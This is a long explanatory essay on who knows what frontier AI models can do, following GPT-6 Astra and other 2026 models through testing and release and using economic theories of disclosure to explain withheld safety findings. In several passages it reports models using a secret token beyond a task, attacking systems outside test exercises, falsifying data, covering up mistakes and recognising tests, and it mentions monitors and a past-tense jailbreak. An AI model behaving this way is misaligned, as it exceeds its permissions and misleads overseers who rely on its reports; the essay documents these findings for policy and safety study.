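# Who knows what frontier AI can do: developers' executives, boards and staff, and governments

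## What is there to know about a frontier model, and who is placed to know it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and their staff learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Many other people then have to make decisions about it, including company directors, officials, legislators, other states, customers, and the engineers who maintain software the model might be able to break into. What they know depends on which tests the developer ran, whom it told about the results, and whether those people could understand them.

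Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. Their textbook case is the sale of a used car, where the seller knows more than the buyer from having driven it. A frontier developer is in the seller's position, but it may also keep using its model for its own purposes before selling access to it, and some of the people a failure would harm are not customers.

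### One model from training to release

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI had been writing about it publicly for nearly four weeks when it released the model on 3 September 2026. The fullest source is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

The developer first trains the model on a large body of data and then refines it, in Astra's case by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever worked. The team in charge knows what data went in and sees skills and bad habits appear. OpenAI's researchers noticed, for instance, that Astra reasoned slightly more often about its own grading and monitoring as training went on. Outsiders learn little from this stage. The card's section on training describes the make-up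 of the data in one sentence: the datasets were diverse, and OpenAI filtered them, among other things to reduce personal information.

Staff then test the model. Some tests are ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. Others measure dangerous capabilities, and staff compare the results with a threshold the company set in advance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

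OpenAI reached that verdict on Astra gradually. In an August statement, it said only that its preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the testers suspected that it had seen some of those flaws in training, so they built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the finished product's protections. The official release took it another 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. This is a safety finding, meaning a result about a model's dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour or weak safeguards, whether it comes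 from a test or from use.

Much of the use of a frontier model begins inside the company that develops it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees give the model real work and real permissions, so they see behaviour that tests miss. The risks also start inside the company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's push for stronger safeguards as covering every stage of training. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and its work was monitored by a system that can page a human.

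OpenAI's researchers forecast how Astra would behave in that setting by having it produce the next step in 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, using simulated tools. Their monitor flagged 34 of Astra's steps as behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

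Outside testers also examined Astra before release. Irregular, a security laboratory, gave it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting security flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, had three days to test it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises in which a route to the internet seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI learned something from these results, because its own test of whether Astra would attack systems outside its task had recorded no attacks. However, the two tests differ in design, and UK AISI cautioned that Astra often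 suspected it was in a simulation.

Release gives everyone else access to the model in stages. The Next Web (2026) reported that selected organisations got Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. Outside users then find weaknesses that nobody at the developer had looked for, and the developer finds its own mistakes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured.

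### Seven kinds of knowledge

Benchmark scores reach the most people, because a score is a single number and makes good advertising. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% score on ExploitBench, but the warning that the score may be inflated is in the system card. Dangerous-capability results cover what the model could do if misused, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Signs of misbehaviour concern what it does unasked, as in the Slack token incident. Weaknesses in safeguards are ways to get around a model's refusals and filters, and a full description of them would also show people how to do so.

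Another kind of knowledge concerns incidents, in which something has gone wrong. Much of OpenAI's caution over Astra stems from an incident in which agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved. Knowledge of internal use covers who in the company works with an unreleased model, on what tasks, and with which permissions. The last kind is knowledge of plans, which outsiders are least able to check. For example, OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August after holding it back for safety reasons, and told the public on 1 September.

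### Who can decide what, and on what view

The table gives the usual position of each group. It is a generalisation from cases like Astra's, and companies differ.

| Group | What it can decide | Scores and dangerous-capability results | Misbehaviour and weak safeguards | Incidents | Internal use and plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | Data and methods; whether to raise a problem | First-hand, for its own runs | Often sees misbehaviour first | Those in its own runs | Its own part |
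| Safety staff | Which tests to run; what to recommend | First-hand | First-hand | Usually early and in detail | Whatever monitoring covers |
| Other staff | How to use the model; whether to speak up | What the company circulates | What they run into at work | What the company circulates | Their own use |
| Executives | Training, internal use, release, pauses | Summaries and recommendations | Summaries | Staff reports | Plans in full, use in summary |
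| Directors | Who runs the company, and within what limits | What executives bring to them | What executives bring to them | What executives bring to them | Strategy; seldom daily use |
| Outside evaluators | What to test with the access they have | Their own results | Their own results, for one version and a few days | What the developer discloses | Little |
| Executive agencies | Rules, enforcement, purchases, warnings | Their own tests, by agreement; reports that the law requires | The same, in part | Reports that law or agreement requires | Little |
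| Legislatures | Laws, budgets, inquiries | Published figures, testimony | Published summaries, testimony | Press, testimony | What witnesses tell them |
| Foreign governments | Their own laws and defences; diplomacy | Published figures; a few run tests | Published summaries; a few run tests | Press, allies | Very little |
| The public | What to buy, whom to vote for | Published figures | Published summaries | Press, company statements | Very little |

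Executives have the widest powers in the table, and they mostly rely on documents when they use them. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group drew on it to make a recommendation, and the leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. The public system card contains a summary of the report that leaves out details that might help an attacker.

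Government access to frontier models does not always follow national borders. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of an OpenAI announcement, describes voluntary agreements with two government bodies, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, which took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026, is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models. By OpenAI's account, it had been testing the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for over a year. So British officials ran their own tests on an American model before its release, while a member of the US Congress who wanted the same information would ordinarily have had to wait for the card or call a witness.

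Journalists decide nothing about the model, but information about it often reaches others through them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had told one outlet first that it could not rule out a Critical rating. After the company reached a decision, Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, briefed reporters. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) includes her explanation.

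### A report, the model, and the means to understand either

A person may have a report of a frontier model's test results, access to the model itself, or the skill and context to interpret either one, but having one of these doesn't mean having the others. Similarly, a patient can have the lab report on his blood, and even a tube of the blood, and still need a doctor to interpret them.

A reader who has a report but lacks context can misjudge what a model can do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological threats. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert baseline used as a warning line. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI's testers counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%. An official who received only the raw score would have wrongly placed the model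 below the warning line.

Even testers with access to a model cannot always check what they need to. UK AISI tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, but could not run the tests needed to verify whether the final version of its safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe. OpenAI replied that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). That may well be true, but it is OpenAI's report on safeguards it built itself, and UK AISI had access to a slightly different version from the one it needed to check.

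Apollo's researchers had the skill and access to test Astra, but they could not conclude much from their three days with it. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples from Apollo's tests included a remark that someone might be testing the model. The researchers concluded that, given the short testing window, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's character.

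### Why developers know more, and when they may keep it to themselves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which over 100 experts contributed, treats information asymmetry as one of four obstacles to managing the risks of AI. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They do not disclose much of this, and some of it is proprietary. The report separates this problem from scientific ignorance, since policymakers would still lack facts that the companies have even if scientists closed every gap in their understanding of these systems.

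Outsiders cannot learn what developers know by repeating their work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If the trend since 2020 continues, the largest training runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027. Companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so an independent researcher may be studying a model that is already out of date. Policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. Several jurisdictions have recently begun to require disclosures and incident reports, but it is too early to know how useful these will be.

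Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. For training data, Bengio and colleagues cite the need to protect intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. They also point out that withholding this information can conceal training on copyrighted or unlicensed work. Training data matters for safety too, because filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, and an auditor who does not know what the data contained has a harder time judging what the model might produce. For development processes and risk assessments, they mention commercial considerations that make sharing difficult, which explain the secrecy more than they justify it.

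How well these reasons justify secrecy depends on what is being withheld. Security is a very good reason for OpenAI to withhold the names of the products in which Astra found flaws, because the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet, but it is a poor reason to be vague about where a dataset came from. Developers can also share information with selected people without making it public. OpenAI left its detailed scenarios of biological attack out of the system card but showed them to selected outside experts for criticism. Stix and colleagues propose something similar for internal deployment, with cleared staff and relevant government agencies receiving information about the capabilities, test results and safeguards of unreleased systems. They were writing in 2025 and said there was a significant information gap about internal deployment.

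### Three conditions that look alike from outside

Suppose criminals use a new model to break into water utilities a few weeks after its release, and nobody had warned the utilities. At least three different sequences of events could have led to this.

Perhaps nobody knew, because the tests had not covered that kind of attack or the model had behaved differently under test. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training, a weakness that testers would be unlikely to think of first. Or perhaps a tester saw the capability, but a team leader or a lawyer did not pass the result on, for reasons ranging from deliberate secrecy to routine. The third possibility is that the result reached someone with the power to delay the release, who did not act because they judged the evidence weak or the delay too expensive.

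The four obstacles in the *International AI Safety Report* match these conditions fairly well. Gaps in scientific understanding lead to cases in which nobody knew, and information asymmetries to cases in which the knowledge did not reach others. The other two, market failures and weak institutions, cause problems even when evidence is available, according to the report. For example, a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. These obstacles need different remedies, because better tests do not inform a director whom no one briefs, and a duty to disclose does not make an executive act on results they have already read.

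Each label applies to a particular person and a particular fact. In the water example, the tester knew, the chief executive did not, and the utilities' regulator may have received a summary too general to act on. Knowledge also comes in degrees. In early August 2026, OpenAI suspected but had not established that Astra was at the Critical level, so "we cannot rule it out" was, as far as the published documents show, a fair statement of what the company knew. "Nobody knew" can be true because nobody ran the test, but that excuses a developer only if it had no good reason to run one. To classify a real case, an investigator needs to find out when a test or a user first produced the result, who received it and in what form, and what that person had the power to stop.

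## How far ahead of outsiders are insiders?

In the 2026 cases with usable dates, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had a new model roughly one to three months before the public could use it, and sometimes longer. They may be further ahead in knowing how the companies train models to behave and how much AI speeds up the companies' own research, but that lead is harder to measure.

### One estimate of the whole lead

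In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris estimated the insiders' advantage in months. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier company, with its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would know n months from now, and asked what n would make the two equally useful for making AI go well. He guessed 2.5 months, which was similar to the median view of the company staff he asked, but he was not very sure and wanted someone to do a proper survey.

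Shlegeris constantly talks to researchers at frontier companies and hears their gossip, so he knows more than most outsiders. For a legislator, n would probably be larger. The estimate measures how useful the information is, so it doesn't show how long a given fact takes to become public.

He thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns safety work. Employees know much more than outsiders about how their company trains a model to behave, which problems tend to come up, and how staff deal with them. For instance, outsiders know very little about how companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misbehaving models because of what they learned inside, but others say it made little difference.

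Insiders have sometimes known about new capabilities months before the public. OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. Shlegeris thinks that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them, and that employees therefore no longer learn about capabilities much earlier than everyone else.

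He puts algorithms last. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. But he thinks few such secrets matter for safety, and he notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't that far behind closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Their developers' methods may be further behind than that, because open-weight models probably learned a lot from the outputs of closed ones.

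### From internal use to release

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), Acharya and Delaney were more worried about what outsiders could not see. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release for months. Acharya and Delaney expected such gaps to widen, because a company whose model speeds up research has a strong reason not to sell it to competitors. They also thought the delay could be useful, since security firms could use a new model to fix flaws before attackers got it.

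The delay was partly due to unfinished work. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model was still under development and that public releases now need a high level of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*.

Anthropic gave unusually exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. They found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April, and offered the model only to selected partners for defensive work. Outside testers, including government organisations, also had access before publication.

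For GPT-6 Astra, the earliest public evidence is a set of mathematical results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In a 1 August post on the paper, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's description of the model as "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". Release began 33 days later.

By then OpenAI had a newer model. According to the company's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), rumours that others had solved two famous problems and a "step change" in its internal model prompted it on 1 September to try the model on such problems. On 5 September the model's agents arrived at a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Astra, which customers had only begun to receive two days earlier, helped turn the proof into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI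 announced the result on 8 September and released 722 manuscripts by the model on 6 October. The model was still not public on 29 November, when Infobae published *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The dates for Claude Mythos 5.2 are less exact. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR learned of, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the month Anthropic finished training each. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 and says that Model 4 remains internal. METR, UK AISI and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger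 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Model | Earliest date inside the company | Access for outside users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Main training finished about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | November 2023 at the latest | September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days to partners |
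| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 at the latest | From 3 September 2026, in stages | At least 33 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Training finished August–September 2026 | 9 November 2026 | About 40 to 100 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 at the latest | None by 29 November 2026 | At least 89 days |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training finished September–October 2026 | None by 11 November 2026 | Still open |

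The released models from 2026 fit Shlegeris's view that gaps between insiders and outsiders have shrunk since GPT-4 and o1. Some of the gap comes from companies continuing to train and test a model after staff start using it, rather than from deliberate withholding. The public can also learn about a model long before being able to use it. OpenAI took only days to announce what its mathematics model had done, while Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published an account of its cyber skills.

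### What a few months are worth

METR's time horizon gives a rough way to convert a lead in months into a difference in capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, a lead of m months multiplies it by 2^(m/d).

With a doubling time of four months, a two-month lead multiplies the length of task a model can handle by about 1.4, and a six-month lead by about 2.8. If the best public model could handle a ten-hour task half the time, a model two months ahead could handle one of about fourteen hours. Shlegeris's 2.5 months would give a factor of about 1.5, the 33 days for Astra 1.2, and the 89 days for the mathematics model 1.7.

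The four-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). UK AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. METR's older estimate was seven months, at which a six-month lead would be a factor of only 1.8. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, estimated growth of about ten times a year, which means a doubling every 3.6 months and a factor of 3.2 for a six-month lead. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027.

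These measurements are now unreliable for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it placed an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. When a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score is only a lower bound on its ability, so the test can't be used to measure how much further ahead an unreleased successor is. The formula also assumes steady growth. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend. If so, 42 days of early access gave insiders a larger lead than the formula implies.

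### Knowledge that only the companies produce

Outsiders can test a released model, but without a company's records they cannot measure how much AI speeds up research inside it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern" on 6 September. It used the term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

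In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The two companies' figures measure different things, and neither shows how much faster new models are improving.

METR tried to answer that question by working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with data on computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's uncertainty range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

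The estimate depends heavily on which data are used. Anthropic had published 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores when it included newer, unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

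Outsiders can check even less. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would worsen the risks. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, in a statement included in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

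In an earlier case, Anthropic's public risk report left out how close its central estimate of AI's research speedup was to a factor of two. The August 2026 report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matched the central estimate in the private version that METR read, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

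Some outsiders had a reasonable idea of the speed-up anyway. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by METR's result, since the companies had been saying much the same in public, but he was surprised that others were. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. So outsiders knew what the companies claimed, but without the internal data they had limited means of deciding whether to believe it.

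Mathematics is easier to check, because a reader can test a proof without having the model that wrote it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts after release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which gives some idea of how often the model failed. But it did not publish its prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the experiment.

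### What an ordinary employee knows

Employees of a frontier company do not know everything the company knows. Companies compartmentalise some information, sharing it only with people judged to need it for their work. Shlegeris estimates that becoming a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Employees also have to wait for news of other companies' work, although they often hear rumours beforehand.

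Even staff close to a model can misjudge it. ChatGPT's reception surprised its builders, and Anthropic's employees may have overestimated their own tools. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a May 2026 review.

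Outsiders sometimes notice things that a company has missed or at least not mentioned. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, were reading a long OpenAI preprint from November about multiplying matrices when they found what may be a major result on a separate problem, open since the early 1970s. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone on OpenAI's team had noticed its significance, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Other specialists have yet to verify the result.

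Shlegeris expects the insiders' lead to shrink while companies compete to release models quickly, and then perhaps to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to delay releases safely. Stix and colleagues similarly warned in 2025 that companies might cut back on releases to keep a competitive advantage. Faster progress would also make the same delay matter more. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a two-month lead would amount to a factor of 2 instead of 1.4.

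## Why does information stop before it reaches those who decide?

A safety finding usually has to pass through several people before it reaches someone who can delay a release. Some of them may prefer to make it vaguer or withhold it, but it can also get lost when everyone is honest. Economists have studied deliberate vagueness and withholding since the early 1980s, mostly with companies and investors in mind, while sociologists and psychologists have studied how information gets lost among honest people. Their explanations predict different things, and a remedy that fits one explanation may not help if another is correct.

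### Why an executive might be vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver who has to make a decision. The two want somewhat different outcomes, and the receiver cannot check what the sender says. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender will report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the reports can carry more information when the two sides' aims are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof of one theorem, which still holds.

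Suppose a chief executive knows how widely a new AI model can safely be released, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (no restrictions). The board chooses the width of the release, and at first it considers every value on the scale equally likely to be the safe limit. The board wants the release to be exactly as wide as that limit. The executive wants it to be wider by an amount b, perhaps because a rival is about to launch. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the width chosen and the width it wanted.

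If b is 0.1, the safe width is 0.5 and the board believes whatever it hears, the executive will say 0.6. A board that expected this would subtract 0.1, the executive would then add more, and soon the board would learn nothing from exact figures. Broad categories can still be informative, because the executive could exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, and the board might then go further than even the executive wants.

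The board responds to each category by choosing its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the executive must be indifferent between the two reports, so the executive's preferred choice (the boundary plus b) must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, then N categories have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the largest possible number of categories is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is less than 1.

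At b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so the executive has two usable reports: "not ready", which covers 0 to 0.3, and "ready", which covers 0.3 to 1. The board responds to the first with a release of width 0.15 and to the second with 0.65. The board learns less from "ready", because it covers everything from a model that needs tight restrictions to one that needs none. At b = 0.01, there can be seven categories. At b = 0.25 or above, there is only one, and the board learns nothing from the executive's report.

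Vague reports hurt both the board and the executive. In the example with two categories, the board's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing. The executive's average loss is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.01 if the executive could make a binding promise in advance to report the exact figure. So an executive who does not yet know the results has a reason to let safety staff report them directly to the board.

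A board that let the executive choose would also lose only about 0.01, less than it loses by deciding on a vague report. But that result assumes that a slightly too wide release is no worse than a slightly too narrow one. If the wide release could lead to a catastrophe, the board would have much more reason to make the decision itself.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may contain an example. The public version gives the research speedup from AI only as less than a factor of two, while the private version includes an estimate. Crawford and Sobel's model would predict this use of a range instead of a number. But ordinary summarising or commercial caution could also explain it, and METR was able to see the estimate.

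Several of the theory's assumptions fit AI companies badly. Directors can ask for the test documents, and an executive who lies to them risks dismissal or a lawsuit. When economists add a penalty for lying to the theory, they find that senders exaggerate in a predictable way, which misleads naive listeners more than experienced ones. Readiness is also more than one number, since a model may be safe to release with respect to biology but still be too good at hacking. And a board may not know how far its executive's wishes differ from its own, so it can't tell how much to discount the executive's claims.

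The executive may not know the safe width either, and may prefer it that way. Someone who will only say "ready" or "not ready" doesn't need to know whether the figure is 0.5 or 0.8. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) makes this argument formally. If a less detailed picture is easier to obtain, a sender who would have withheld the details has no reason to acquire them. The sender then passes on everything they know, but the receiver is no better off than if the sender had learned the details and withheld them.

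In such a case, nobody knew because somebody chose not to find out. Frontier developers are less likely to avoid learning about the abilities they sell, because they need to know those in detail. Deliberate ignorance is more plausible when finding out would require an expensive test with no commercial use, such as a long laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen.

### Silence about test results

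Some findings are hard to lie about. For example, a developer can publish or withhold a test report signed by an outside laboratory, but it can't easily change the score. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began developing theories of this situation in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes these from theories like Crawford and Sobel's, in which the sender can say anything.

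Grossman and Milgrom's argument leads to the optimistic conclusion that nearly all developers would choose to publish their test results. Suppose that a test of a model's safeguards gives a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and higher scores better, and that everyone knows the developer has a score. If people assumed that silent developers had an average score of 0.5, those with scores above 0.5 would publish. Silence would then imply a score between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so developers with scores above 0.25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with the very worst scores have nothing to gain from publishing.

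Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that no silent group of developers can last. If a group stayed silent, readers would assume each member had the group's average score. The best members score above that average, so they would gain by publishing.

The argument fails if readers cannot tell whether a result exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers can withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings, because a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) finds in a more general setting that complete honesty cannot be a stable outcome when there is doubt about what the sender knows.

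Let q be the probability that the developer has a result. A developer with no result cannot prove it. Developers will publish scores above some threshold T and withhold those below it, and at the threshold they must be indifferent, so T has to equal the score that readers infer from silence. Silence comes either from developers with no result, with probability 1 − q and an expected score of 1/2, or from those with a score below T, with probability qT and an average score of T/2. Therefore

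T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

Multiplying out gives qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0. The positive solution is T = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q. Developers withhold scores below about 0.41 when q is 0.5, and below about 0.24 when q is 0.9. As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the unravelling argument works again.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Scores it withholds | Chance it publishes a result | Chance it withholds one | Chance it has none |
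|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 75% | Below 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | Below 0.24 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| 99% | Below 0.09 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

A duty to test therefore increases disclosure even if it includes no duty to publish, because more developers have results and developers with results publish a larger share of them. But the chance that a developer is withholding a bad result barely changes between the first row and the third. Readers should still become more suspicious of silence, because about three in ten silent developers are hiding something at 50%, and about seven in ten are at 90%.

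This works only if outsiders know that the duty to test exists and that developers mostly comply. If a company runs every required test but outsiders can't tell, they will keep giving it the benefit of the doubt. A public register of tests that developers have started, like clinical trial registers, would remove much of the doubt about whether tests were run, without revealing any results.

Developers may also keep quiet because disclosure is costly. In the version Smith attributes to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, a company that pays c to disclose will withhold every result below 2c, if results are uniformly distributed on the same scale. This version fits the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic better than Dye's theory does. Readers knew that the redacted evidence existed, so Anthropic could not have been passing itself off as a company with no evidence. The reasons it gave also concerned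 the costs of disclosure.

The cost theory is often criticized for assuming that the cost is the same for every result. That assumption is clearly wrong for weaknesses in safeguards, because the worst findings are often the most useful to attackers.

AI test results are also harder to sort into good and bad news than company earnings are. A very high score on a hacking test, like the one on Astra's launch page, impresses customers but may also alarm regulators. Smith describes a theory by Alfred Wagenhofer in which another party may respond to good news in a way that harms the company, and the company sometimes discloses only middling results. An AI developer worried about both its customers and its regulator could do the same.

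Companies are often more open than these theories predict. Smith cites research finding that the theories cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear being sued. Mother Jones reported that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour by its models, including covering up mistakes and making up data. A company that cared only about its immediate image would probably have withheld at least some of them.

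A published score may not reflect how the model behaves in use. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but much less well when a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. He offers this as a hypothesis drawn from six cases that he rated himself. If he is right, even a developer that disclosed everything would pass on its own mistaken view of the model.

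### Why a strict board may hear less

Directors advise the chief executive, which is easier if they know a lot about the company, and they also monitor the executive, sometimes by blocking a plan. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira showed in a 2007 theoretical model how monitoring can undermine advising. An executive who shares information gets better advice, but also shows the board what other options the company has, which makes it easier for the board to intervene. If the board is independent enough, the executive will withhold information because the better advice isn't worth the risk of intervention.

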